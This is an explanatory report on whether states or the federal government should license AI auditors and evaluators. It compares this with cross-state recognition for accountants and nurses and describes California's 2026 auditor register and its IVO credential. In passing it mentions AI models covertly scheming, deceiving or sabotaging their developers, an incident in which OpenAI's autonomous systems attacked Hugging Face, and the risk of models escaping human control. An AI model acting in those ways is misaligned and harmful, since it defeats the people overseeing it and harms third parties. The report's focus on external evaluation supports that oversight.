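# State or Federal Licences for AI Auditors and Evaluators

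## What a licence does and whom it would cover in AI

A licence is a government's permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, states issue most occupational licences. They license barbers and electricians, and also many intermediaries, the people and firms whose judgement or service others rely on in a transaction. Examples include accountants who audit companies' books, agents who sell insurance policies and brokers who arrange mortgages. Outside organisations that test AI models, or check whether AI developers keep their safety promises, are also intermediaries, but they have so far worked without a licence. California and Illinois now have statutes on who may do such work, and a bill in Congress would create a single federal licence for auditors of the largest developers.

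### Why governments license intermediaries

The usual justification for a licence is that clients cannot easily judge the work. A householder who hires a bad plumber finds out when the pipe leaks, but a careless audit opinion looks much like a careful one until something goes wrong, perhaps years later. Economists call services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards "credence goods". In markets for such services, careful sellers, whose costs are higher, may lose business to careless ones. A licence sets a minimum standard by requiring an examination, supervised experience or a clean record before anyone may practise.

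A second reason to license auditors, and probably the more important one in AI, is that most of the people harmed by a bad audit never paid for it. Investors rely on audited accounts, but the company hires the auditor and may prefer a lenient one. Giving the company better information would not solve this, because its own interests are part of the problem. Outsiders need someone who has power over the auditor and owes nothing to the client. A licensing board can fill that role, since it can hear complaints, impose fines and revoke licences. People whom a dangerous AI model might harm are in a similar position to investors, but even further removed from the audit, since many of them will never have used the model.

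Licences keep some competent people out and raise prices. A licensing examination is also only as good as the examiners' knowledge of what good work looks like, which makes AI an awkward case. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and two colleagues expect outside assessment to reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal review, but they add that it remains notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

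### Licences and similar credentials

People often use "licence" loosely for credentials that work differently. In most states a barber must pass an examination to get a licence, and cutting hair for money without one is an offence. Registration requires less. A home-improvement contractor in Pennsylvania must register with the attorney general, pay a fee and show proof of insurance, but does not have to pass a skills test.

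Certification is a mark of skill, usually from a private body, and people can generally work without it. A car mechanic may pass the examinations of the National Institute for Automotive Service Excellence and display its badge, but mechanics without the badge can also do repairs. Accreditation applies to organisations and covers only the specific work assessed. A laboratory that tests toys for lead gains it when a recognised body inspects its methods and equipment and finds it competent to run those tests.

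A credential's name does not reliably show whether it is a licence. A certified public accountant, for example, holds a licence despite the word "certified". It is therefore safer to classify a credential in an AI statute by what a person may not do without it than by what the statute calls it.

A licence can belong to a person or a firm, and accountancy uses both. An accountant passes an examination, holds the licence in their own name and keeps it when they change jobs. The firm generally needs a separate permit to issue audit reports, which depends on who owns the firm and whether other accountants have reviewed its work. If the firm loses its permit, staff who did nothing wrong can keep their licences. For AI, the choice between the two is not obvious. Much of an evaluator's competence depends on what an organisation provides, such as test software, secure computers and a mix of specialists.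 But the teams that enter a developer's offices are small, so losing two or three people could leave an organisation unable to do work for which it still held a permit.

### Audits and evaluations

An AI audit checks a developer or a system against a law, a standard, or the developer's own published safety framework. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which specialises in models that covertly work against their developers, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with versions saved before release.

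One engagement from early 2026 required both kinds of work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable ("frontier") models, to review that argument. METR (2026) checked the evidence much as an auditor checks accounts. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

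It still agreed with the conclusion. Its own evaluations had since given evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. The audit therefore found the argument inadequate, but the evaluations supported its conclusion. A reviewer trained only in evidence and sampling could have concluded only that the claim was unproven, while one who only ran tests on the model would have had no reason to open the survey and find the miscount.

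METR reviewed the same part of Anthropic's next risk report in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Whether a developer has crossed a threshold in its own framework is an audit question, and answering it requires someone who can measure a model.

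Assessors can also be able to review an experiment but lack the means to run it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it with further training. OpenAI did not ask outsiders to run that experiment because, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the infrastructure and expertise are uncommon outside the major laboratories. Outside assessors instead reviewed OpenAI's methods and results, and their comments changed the final procedure. On that evidence, very few assessors would qualify for a licence that required every holder to repeat the developer's largest experiments.

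A deeper difficulty with the word "audit" is that it implies a standard to check against, as accountants have. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would address this by having developers write down their safety claims first and evaluators then verify or falsify them, with much of the practice borrowed from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

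### Who does the work in late 2026

Many firms assess simple AI systems, but very few assess the most complex ones. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes proposals that range from checks on simple systems with one well-defined use to tests of complex models with many uses. Hiring software is at the simple end. A 2021 New York City law requires largely statistical audits that compare how often a hiring tool favours candidates of different sexes and races. Small specialist firms do audits like this, while the large accounting firms sell assurance on clients' AI systems as an extension of their existing reviews of other software. Bogen and colleagues report that the New York law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Its limited effect is therefore weak evidence about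 the auditors' skill.

Few outside organisations evaluate the strongest models. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced arrangements with six. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Irregular, which assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, and the British and American government institutes that test models make nine. This counts only organisations that developers have given access, so it may leave out others that could do the work.

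The teams are also small. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. For its autumn study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Computing costs further limit who can do this work. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 of model usage, which OpenAI supplied free. Without free usage, an evaluator would have needed a large budget or had to run a smaller investigation. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the models involved in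 the attack.

### On what terms developers let them in

Until recently, most outsiders tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses a good deal. A model can do damage inside the company long before the public sees it, and many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The paper therefore argues for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the developer's offices. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders the kind of access employees have.

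In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the developer they examine, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work on those terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the working arrangement. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

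That last power mattered three weeks after the announcement, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers how far they rested on the missing material. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report because it could help competitors. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

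OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. It may not publish anything about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce warns that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

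*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo Research, which cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics objected that assessors may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved beforehand, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. The terms are nevertheless looser than in 2025, when OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications before release.

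Funding is the least settled part. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn study, though it accepted free use of the models, and Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. The deal is hard to reconcile with the rule against financial dependence that Anthropic published a month later.

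### An evaluator in one state, a developer in another

Suppose an evaluator with its office and staff in state A agrees to examine a developer in state B, whose model people use in all fifty states. Whose permission does the evaluator need, and who can revoke it?

Under the voluntary agreements of 2026, the developer chooses the evaluator, screens its staff, rules on requests for access and can decline to renew. A licensing requirement would mean that an evaluator needed a government's permission as well as the developer's. The developer could still refuse access to a licensed evaluator unless the same law required developers to grant it.

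It is also unclear which government should do the licensing. Suppose an evaluator is based in state A and the developer in state B. Officials in A are best placed to inspect the evaluator, because it keeps its records and employs its staff there. But a team embedded with the developer works in B, while a team that tests the model remotely may never go there. Most of the people a missed danger could harm live in the other forty-eight states. Any of those states might require developers offering a model to its residents to produce a report from an auditor it has approved. If every state did this, with its own application and test, an auditor would need fifty approvals to report on one model.

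Withdrawing a licence is harder still. If officials in state A revoke the evaluator's licence because it hid a payment from the developer, state C may already have accepted the evaluator's report and would have to decide whether to keep relying on it. If the evaluator's work was poor but harmed nobody in state A, officials there have little reason to pay for an investigation. Officials in state C have good reason to investigate, but the evaluator's files and staff are in another state, and they cannot revoke a licence that state A issued.

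## How a licence from one state comes to count in another

States have long had several ways to let accountants and nurses work across state lines. These arrangements differ in what a state compares before it accepts an outsider, who decides, whose rules apply to the work and who can punish bad work. Below, the "home" state is the state that issued the licence, and the "host" state is where its holder wants to work.

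### New licences, endorsement and bilateral deals

In the simplest arrangement, the second state disregards the first state's licence. A lawyer admitted in New York who wants to practise in California generally has to pass a California bar examination. California decides whether the lawyer is good enough, sets the rules for the work and disciplines the people it has admitted. Its regulators do not need to know how New York examines lawyers. The drawback is that the applicant has to study for months and pay a fee, and may have to do it all again in the next state.

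Endorsement spares applicants from repeating some requirements. The host state's board compares the applicant's existing qualifications with its own requirements and issues a second licence if they match. Nurses moving to California, for example, do not retake the national nursing examination, but California's board checks that they passed it and that their education meets the state's rules. The nurse then has two licences, and each state enforces its rules on the licence it issued. If one board suspends a licence, the other generally has to open its own case before it can do the same.

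Under bilateral reciprocity, two governments compare their licensing requirements once, when they negotiate, and then accept each other's licensees with little further inquiry. American accountants have such an agreement with Canada. The National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA, 2026) reports that it recently helped to rework the agreement. A foreign accountant who uses such an agreement still takes a qualifying examination on American standards, and a state board issues the licence and can revoke it.

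Bilateral deals become unmanageable as the number of parties grows. Fifty states would need 1,225 agreements to cover every pair, and a change in one state's requirements could reopen forty-nine of them. Reciprocity can also shut out competent people, since a state may refuse licensees from another state simply because that state refuses its licensees.

### How an accountant works in a second state

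Certified public accountants (CPAs) have gone further than most occupations in making one licence work nationwide. New York passed the first CPA law in 1896, and the profession published a model bill for other states in 1916. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body, and the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) jointly write its successor, the *Uniform Accountancy Act* (2025). This model act binds only where a legislature adopts it. Fifty-five jurisdictions license CPAs: the states, the District of Columbia and four territories.

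The model act reserves fairly little work to licensees. Anyone may prepare a tax return or advise on management. Only CPAs may issue standard reports on audited, reviewed or compiled accounts. (Auditors of listed companies also answer to a federal regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.)

Recognition between states depends heavily on a common examination, the Uniform CPA Examination, which every jurisdiction uses. Candidates take three core sections, on auditing, financial reporting and taxation, and choose a fourth from three specialist subjects. Each board may set its own passing grade, but the model act directs boards to keep passing grades as uniform as they can. A board in Tennessee therefore knows what a pass in Ohio means without assessing the universities there.

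Suppose an accountant in Columbus, Ohio, agrees to audit a manufacturer in Tennessee. Section 23 of the model act gives her a practice privilege, the right to work in a second state on her home-state licence. Her Ohio licence must be in good standing, and Ohio must have required her, when it first licensed her, to show that she had passed the common examination and met one of three combinations of education and experience. She does not have to notify Tennessee's board or file anything with it.

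In exchange she accepts Tennessee's accountancy law, its board's rules and its power to discipline her. Ohio's board becomes her agent for receiving legal papers, so Tennessee can start a case without tracking her down. Tennessee can end her privilege to work there, but only Ohio can revoke her licence. If Ohio revokes it, she has to stop working in Tennessee too.

The model act also addresses the risk that a home board will have little reason to care about harm in other states. Ohio's board must investigate any complaint that another state's accountancy board makes about an accountant it licenses, and it can punish that accountant for conduct in Tennessee that would have broken Tennessee's rules. If AI licensing laws copied this clause, an official who received a bad report from an out-of-state AI evaluator could force an inquiry in the same way. The clause cannot guarantee a thorough inquiry,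 however. Licensees' fees typically fund accountancy boards, and the commentary to the model act warns that the boards' effectiveness can depend on adequate staff. The few organisations that now evaluate frontier models could hardly support even one such board on fees alone.

If the accountant moves her main office to Nashville, the privilege is no longer enough and she needs a Tennessee licence. NASBA's National Qualification Appraisal Service can verify that her qualifications match the model act, after which the application is mostly a form and a fee. Under the model act, an accountant whose education falls short can instead offer four years of experience, gained after passing the examination and within the ten years before the application.

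She must issue the audit itself through her firm, which needs an Ohio permit because it has an office in Ohio. The firm can audit in Tennessee without a Tennessee permit if licensed CPAs hold a majority of its ownership and votes, and if it undergoes peer review. In a peer review, CPAs from outside the firm study its professional work and check that the people who sign its reports are competent to do so. Boards may require a review every three years. A firm that doesn't meet both conditions needs a permit in each state where it wants to audit.

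Examinations test a person once, often at the start of a career. Peer review makes up for this by giving the host state some evidence about the firm's recent work, although the reviewers come from the same profession. For AI evaluators, who depend heavily on their organisations, this part of the accountants' system may be more useful than the examination.

### How the 150-hour rule strained recognition

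Until 2025 the model act achieved much the same result by comparing states' licensing requirements. A host board asked whether the visitor's home state had requirements "substantially equivalent" to those in the model act: good character, the common examination, a year's experience and 150 semester hours of university education. NASBA's appraisal service compared each state's law with that list. If a state passed, the CPAs it licensed could generally practise in other states.

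Judging equivalence state by state took little work, because one comparison covered everyone a state had licensed, and it worked widely. NASBA listed all 55 jurisdictions as substantially equivalent. *CPA licensure*, from the Minnesota Society of CPAs, reported that accountants could practise across state lines in 54 jurisdictions.

The weak point was the 150-hour requirement, which effectively added a fifth year of university, since a bachelor's degree usually takes 120 hours. As employers struggled to find accountants, states began to let candidates substitute a second year of work for the extra study. Ohio was the first to enact this option, in January 2025, according to the trade publication CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025).

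Under the old test, a state that began to admit accountants with 120 hours put the mobility of its existing accountants at risk. NASBA warned that its appraisal service might find such a state no longer equivalent. An Ohio accountant with 150 hours and twenty years in practice could then have lost her automatic right to work in Tennessee because Ohio had begun to admit other people with 120. According to AICPA guidance, she could apply to be judged on her own qualifications if the host state was willing to assess individuals. Otherwise she would need a full licence there.

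Two years earlier, MECPA (2023), Maine's society of CPAs, had objected in a set of questions and answers that judging individuals "runs counter to the mobility framework", because each visitor would have to notify the host board. The ninth edition of the model act avoided this problem by dropping the notice requirement. AICPA and NASBA's *Exposure Draft Uniform Accountancy Act* (2025) was open for comment until 3 May 2025, and the new edition took effect ten days later, according to NASBA (2025).

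The commentary to the new edition explains why boards can manage without notice. Anyone who complains has to identify the accountant anyway, and boards can now look up licences online. The accountant and the firm have also consented to the host board's authority by working in its state.

Judging accountants individually lets each state change its rules at its own pace without taking away the right of accountants it has already licensed to practise elsewhere. If a state opens an unusually easy route to a licence, only the accountants who took it lose their automatic right to practise in other states. The drawback is that nobody has to check a visiting accountant's eligibility before the work begins. Under the old test, a client in Tennessee could look up whether Ohio was on the list. Now the client has to know how a particular accountant qualified, and the board may not learn that she was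 ineligible until something has gone wrong.

The new test still depends on a shared standard. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, NASBA, 2025) lists three accepted combinations of education and experience. They are a graduate degree with one year of experience, a bachelor's degree plus 30 credit hours with one year, and a bachelor's degree alone with two years. All three also require the common examination. A newly licensed CPA whose state used some other combination would have no automatic right to work in other states. CPAs who already held practice privileges on 31 December 2024 are an exception and keep them.

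By June 2026, about 42 states and Puerto Rico had passed laws creating new routes to a CPA licence, CFO Dive reported. Missouri's governor signed a bill in July, which would bring the count to about 43 (Hagy, 2026, *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*). The District of Columbia's mayor signed one in August, which then went to Congress for a 30-day review (Hagy, 2026, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*). The other states without such a law in June were Florida, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Dakota, Rhode Island and Wyoming.

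Fewer states seem to have adopted the individual test for visitors. MNCPA's *When individual mobility goes into effect for each state* listed 26 states in February 2026. The test was already in force in 22, and the other four had set start dates between July and November. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the February list is older than the June count, but a state can also pass one reform without the other.

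The mismatch affects students' decisions. CFO Dive interviewed Spencer Leventhal, a new graduate who will work in New York, where the law now offers a route without the 150 hours. He is applying for a master's degree anyway, because he may want to move to a state such as Florida that still requires them. Maryland tried to avoid this kind of problem by securing recognition for visiting accountants in 2025, a year before it created the new route for its own candidates.

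### How uniform laws drift apart

States that adopt a uniform licensing law accept each other's licences only if the law contains a clause to that effect, such as section 23. Without one, two states with identical statutes would still require separate licences. The uniform text gives states a common standard, so they don't have to compare requirements pair by pair. A model act serves the same purpose for insurance agents.

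States share a standard only while their legislatures keep to the model text, and nothing obliges them to. States can adopt the model accountancy act "in whole or in part" (NASBA, 2025). Its drafters urge states to adopt all of it, but they also left blanks and brackets for local choices and made many clauses easy to remove.

Vermont and Pennsylvania both wrote substantial equivalency into their statutes, but with different rules for deciding it. Under Vermont's code as of January 2024, reproduced on FindLaw, the state's own board decided whether another state's requirements were equivalent. Pennsylvania's code as of January 2025, also on FindLaw, required any such finding to be consistent with that of NASBA's appraisal service. If the service had ruled against Ohio, Pennsylvania would have had to follow, while Vermont's board could have reached its own view. The difference mattered little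 while all 55 jurisdictions passed the test, but it would have mattered as soon as one failed.

Start dates cause temporary differences too. Vermont's new route took effect as soon as the governor signed it in June 2026. MNCPA lists start dates of 1 October 2026 for Alabama and 31 December for Arizona. New York's law was due to take effect in November, but in the spring students were still waiting to hear whether the old rule would apply to those who had already started the examination process.

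Even the model act is no longer consistent. Section 23 now accepts an accountant with a bachelor's degree and two years of experience, but the official commentary printed beneath it still makes the 150-hour rule a condition of equivalence and cites the clause on consent to discipline by its old number. A drafter who copied the new text and relied on the old commentary could easily write a muddled law.

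AICPA and NASBA are discussing a tenth edition of the model bill. According to NASBA, state boards at regional meetings in June 2026 asked for greater uniformity and a common definition of the practice of public accountancy, 110 years after the first model bill. State rules may next diverge on firm ownership. Private-equity investors are moving into accounting, and a NASBA task force is preparing a range of policy options for the states. If states choose different ownership limits, a firm that meets its home state's rules may no longer meet those of neighbouring states.

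### The nurses' compact

An interstate compact leaves states much less room to amend, because it is a contract among them that each legislature enacts in substantially the same words. It usually creates a joint commission to make rules and check that members comply. The Nurse Licensure Compact is the oldest compact for a licensed profession.

A nurse who lives in a member state applies to that state's board for a multistate licence, which has the same requirements in every member state. According to NCSBN, the national council of state nursing boards, the nurse must have passed the national examination, have no restrictions on an existing licence and clear state and federal fingerprint-based criminal-record checks. *Nursing Compact States*, a guide from the agency Triage Staffing, lists eleven requirements in all, including graduation from an approved programme. A nurse who meets the state's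 own rules but not all of the compact's can still receive an ordinary licence for that state alone.

With a multistate licence, a nurse can work in any other member state, in person or by telehealth. The nurse must follow the nursing law of the state where the patient is, so a nurse in Texas who advises a patient in Iowa must follow Iowa's. That rule works because a patient is in one place at a time, and it would be harder to apply to an AI audit, which has no single location.

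The nursing compact divides discipline between states much as the accountants' system does. A host state can withdraw the nurse's privilege to work there, but only the home state can suspend or revoke the licence. The home board must treat misconduct in another member state as seriously as if it had happened at home. If the home board restricts the licence, the nurse loses the right to work in all the other member states until the board lifts the restriction. Member states report disciplinary action to a shared database, Nursys, so a nurse cannot hide it just by moving to another state.

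ICNLCA's *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report*, from the joint commission that runs the compact, traces the idea to a 1996 task force that wanted a licence "recognized nationally and enforced locally". The first states put the compact into operation in 2000, but concern that it did not require criminal-record checks slowed its adoption. Its sponsors redrafted it in 2013 and 2014 with uniform requirements. The new version came into force in July 2017, when North Carolina became the 26th state to enact it.

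That history suggests that many states will not accept other states' licences on trust alone. But the missing requirement concerned nurses' criminal records. It is little evidence of whether states would accept each other's tests of skill, because nurses already had a national examination.

The compact now has 43 members: 41 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. Some did not start issuing multistate licences when they joined. Connecticut began only in October 2025, NCSBN reported, and the two territories were still preparing then. Opposition persists elsewhere. New York's governor has put the compact in her budget proposals more than once, but the legislature has left it out. In Michigan, two nurses' unions are fighting a bill that has passed the lower house.

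A compact's commission can change its own rules very easily, but changing the compact's text is very hard. Since 2024 a commission rule has required nurses who move between member states to apply for a licence in the new state within 60 days. The commission made that rule for every member, whereas a change for accountants requires each state's legislature or board to act. But the nursing compact's uniform requirements are part of its text, which the commission cannot rewrite alone. All Nursing Schools, a student guide, notes that when the sponsors added these requirements, even the original members had to enact the new version. Having to re-enact a compact would be a serious drawback in AI evaluation, where a test of competence could go out of date within a year.

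Other professions have copied the nurses' compact. The commission's report reproduces a count by the Council of State Governments, which found 423 enactments of occupational compacts by August 2025. The physicians' compact had 44 members, the psychologists' had 43, and the massage therapists' had five. Accountants are not on the list because they built their system without a compact. California and New York had joined none of the listed compacts. An AI auditors' compact without California would leave out the state where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

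### Universal recognition

A state can also accept licence holders from other states without an agreement, a model act or a compact. Arizona did so in 2019 with a law covering most of the occupations it licenses. A person who settles in Arizona can obtain an Arizona licence if they have held one for at least a year in another state, for the same work and at the same level. They must also have a clean disciplinary record and have met the other state's education, experience and examination requirements. The licensing board may test them on Arizona law, but it does not check whether the other state's requirements were as demanding as Arizona's.

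The newcomer then works under Arizona's rules, and Arizona's board can discipline them. The law is therefore a fast form of endorsement rather than a practice privilege. It helps an electrician who moves to Phoenix, but it would do little for an evaluator sending six people to a developer's offices for a few months, because those people would not be moving there.

More than twenty states have since passed broad recognition laws, but many kept some comparison of requirements. Pennsylvania's law, also from 2019, lets a board refuse an applicant whose home state's requirements were not substantially equivalent to Pennsylvania's. This protects the host state from lax standards elsewhere, but it requires the case-by-case checking that Arizona wanted to avoid.

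Arizona's approach probably works best for established occupations, where most states have similar requirements and any gross failure would have come to light. In a new occupation, a state using it would be relying on whichever state had the easiest licence, because an applicant could qualify there, wait a year and move. The residence requirement would deter individuals more than a firm that could open an office anywhere.

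In the table, a "shared standard" means a test of competence that the states concerned have agreed on or adopted in common.

| Mechanism | What the decision-maker compares | Who decides | Whose rules govern the work | Who can discipline | Shared standard of competence required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New licence in each state | The applicant with the host's own requirements, from scratch | Host board | Host state's | Host board | No |
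| Endorsement | The applicant's existing record with the host's requirements | Host board | Host state's | Each board, for the licence it issued | No |
| Bilateral reciprocity | The two parties' requirements, once, during negotiation | The negotiators, then the host board for each applicant | Host state's | Each board, for the licence it issued | Yes, but only between the two parties |
| Substantial equivalency with practice privilege | The home state's requirements (old test) or the individual's qualifications (new test) with the model act | Boards, often with NASBA's advice; under the new test, usually nobody in advance | Host state's | Both boards; only the home board can revoke the licence | Yes |
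| Uniform law or model act | Each state's statute with the model text | Each legislature | Depends on the recognition clause | Depends on the recognition clause | Yes; the text supplies it while states keep to it |
| Interstate compact | The applicant with the compact's uniform requirements | Home board | Host state's (for nurses, where the patient is) | Both boards; only the home board can revoke the licence | Yes |
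| Universal recognition | Whether the applicant holds a licence for the same work elsewhere | Host board, with little discretion | Host state's | Each board, for the licence it issued | No in Arizona; some later laws require equivalent standards |

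## What state laws on AI auditors now say

No state yet requires AI auditors to prove their skill to a regulator before they may work, as accountants must. California and Illinois both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. California will register auditors and give some of them an official mark of expertise, but it does not require any developer to hire an auditor. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, but it lets them choose the auditor and does not require the auditor to have a credential. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, and a bill in Minnesota proposed a licence.

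### California's register

Two acts became law in California on 9 September 2026, both administered by the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, the stricter one, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the act's final text.

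Checking whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework would probably count, because another California law requires such developers to publish one and comply with it. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon probably would not count, because it measures the model, not the company's controls. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are harder to classify because they included some of each.

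To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure, which must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The act does not direct the agency to evaluate that explanation. The agency publishes what it receives, except trade secrets, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

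A weak auditor can therefore register by filling in the form honestly, much as a home-improvement contractor can in Pennsylvania. The act lets the agency change this, before or after 2029, by adopting further professional standards, including standards of competence.

Most of the act's requirements concern how auditors work after they register. The people on an audit must collectively have the knowledge and skills it requires. They must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few for frontier models. An auditor may not check its own work, or audit a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of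 the audit.

The rule on auditors moving to jobs with the client is weaker. Individual auditors may not seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for a further 12 months, but the final text lets them start the day after the audit ends. Because the field has so few specialists, developers are an obvious next employer, and an auditor who hopes for an offer has some reason to be lenient.

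The auditor must give the client a report that covers the results, possible remedies and the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Neither the auditor nor the client has to publish it. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. It can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. The act sets no fines and states no penalty for auditing without registering, so enforcement against an unregistered firm would have to rely on other laws.

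The agency may charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of the scheme. AB 1405 also covers audits of simpler systems, so the few frontier evaluators need not bear that cost alone.

### The exception for accountants

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor with a California accountancy licence automatically satisfies the act's rules on independence, competence and the contents of reports if the auditor complies with the state's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and standards. The report must still address the subjects the act requires.

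The exception extends to accountants authorised under Article 5.1 of California's accountancy law. Counsel Stack's *California § 5096.1* (2026) titles that article "Practice Privileges". The version in LegalFix's *Section 5096* (2019) allowed an accountant whose main place of business was in another state to practise in California on a home-state licence, subject to conditions. This exception is the only provision in either California act that gives legal effect to another state's licence.

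So the Ohio accountant who audited a manufacturer in Tennessee could, if she met the conditions, register in California and follow her own profession's rules instead of those in AB 1405. The public may lose little protection on independence, since accountants have long had their own detailed rules. The concession on competence is bigger, because she need not have been tested on AI. The AICPA's code does require professional competence, so she should turn down work she cannot do. But an evaluator that has spent years testing frontier models and employs no accountants would have to meet every rule in the act.

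Her firm's position is less clear. The exception names firms with a California permit, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 5096.12* shows that an out-of-state firm without a California office can practise there through an accountant who holds the privilege. AB 1405 could be read as covering or excluding such a firm.

Complaints against accountants are also handled differently. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board can revoke an out-of-state accountant's privilege to practise in California, according to its *Practice Privilege Reporting Requirements*. California in effect relies on an existing system to recognise and discipline accountants, and has no comparable system for other AI auditors.

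### California's mark of expertise

The companion act, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential. The agency will be able to designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It sets no date for the first designation.

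Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, have staff with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. This is much more to judge than the registration form provides. The agency may find it difficult, and the act requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers' engineers will therefore help shape the criteria for the people who check developers, though few people elsewhere know the models well.

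An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO depends operationally on the company. It is unclear how this applies to the free use of models that METR and Transluce have accepted from developers. An evaluator that could not have done its work without free use of a developer's models seems at least somewhat dependent on that developer. But if the agency forbade evaluators from accepting it, some of the most capable ones might be unable to afford their work.

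An IVO can lose its designation for reasons that include false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each year it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and report any change in its governance or funding that bears on its independence.

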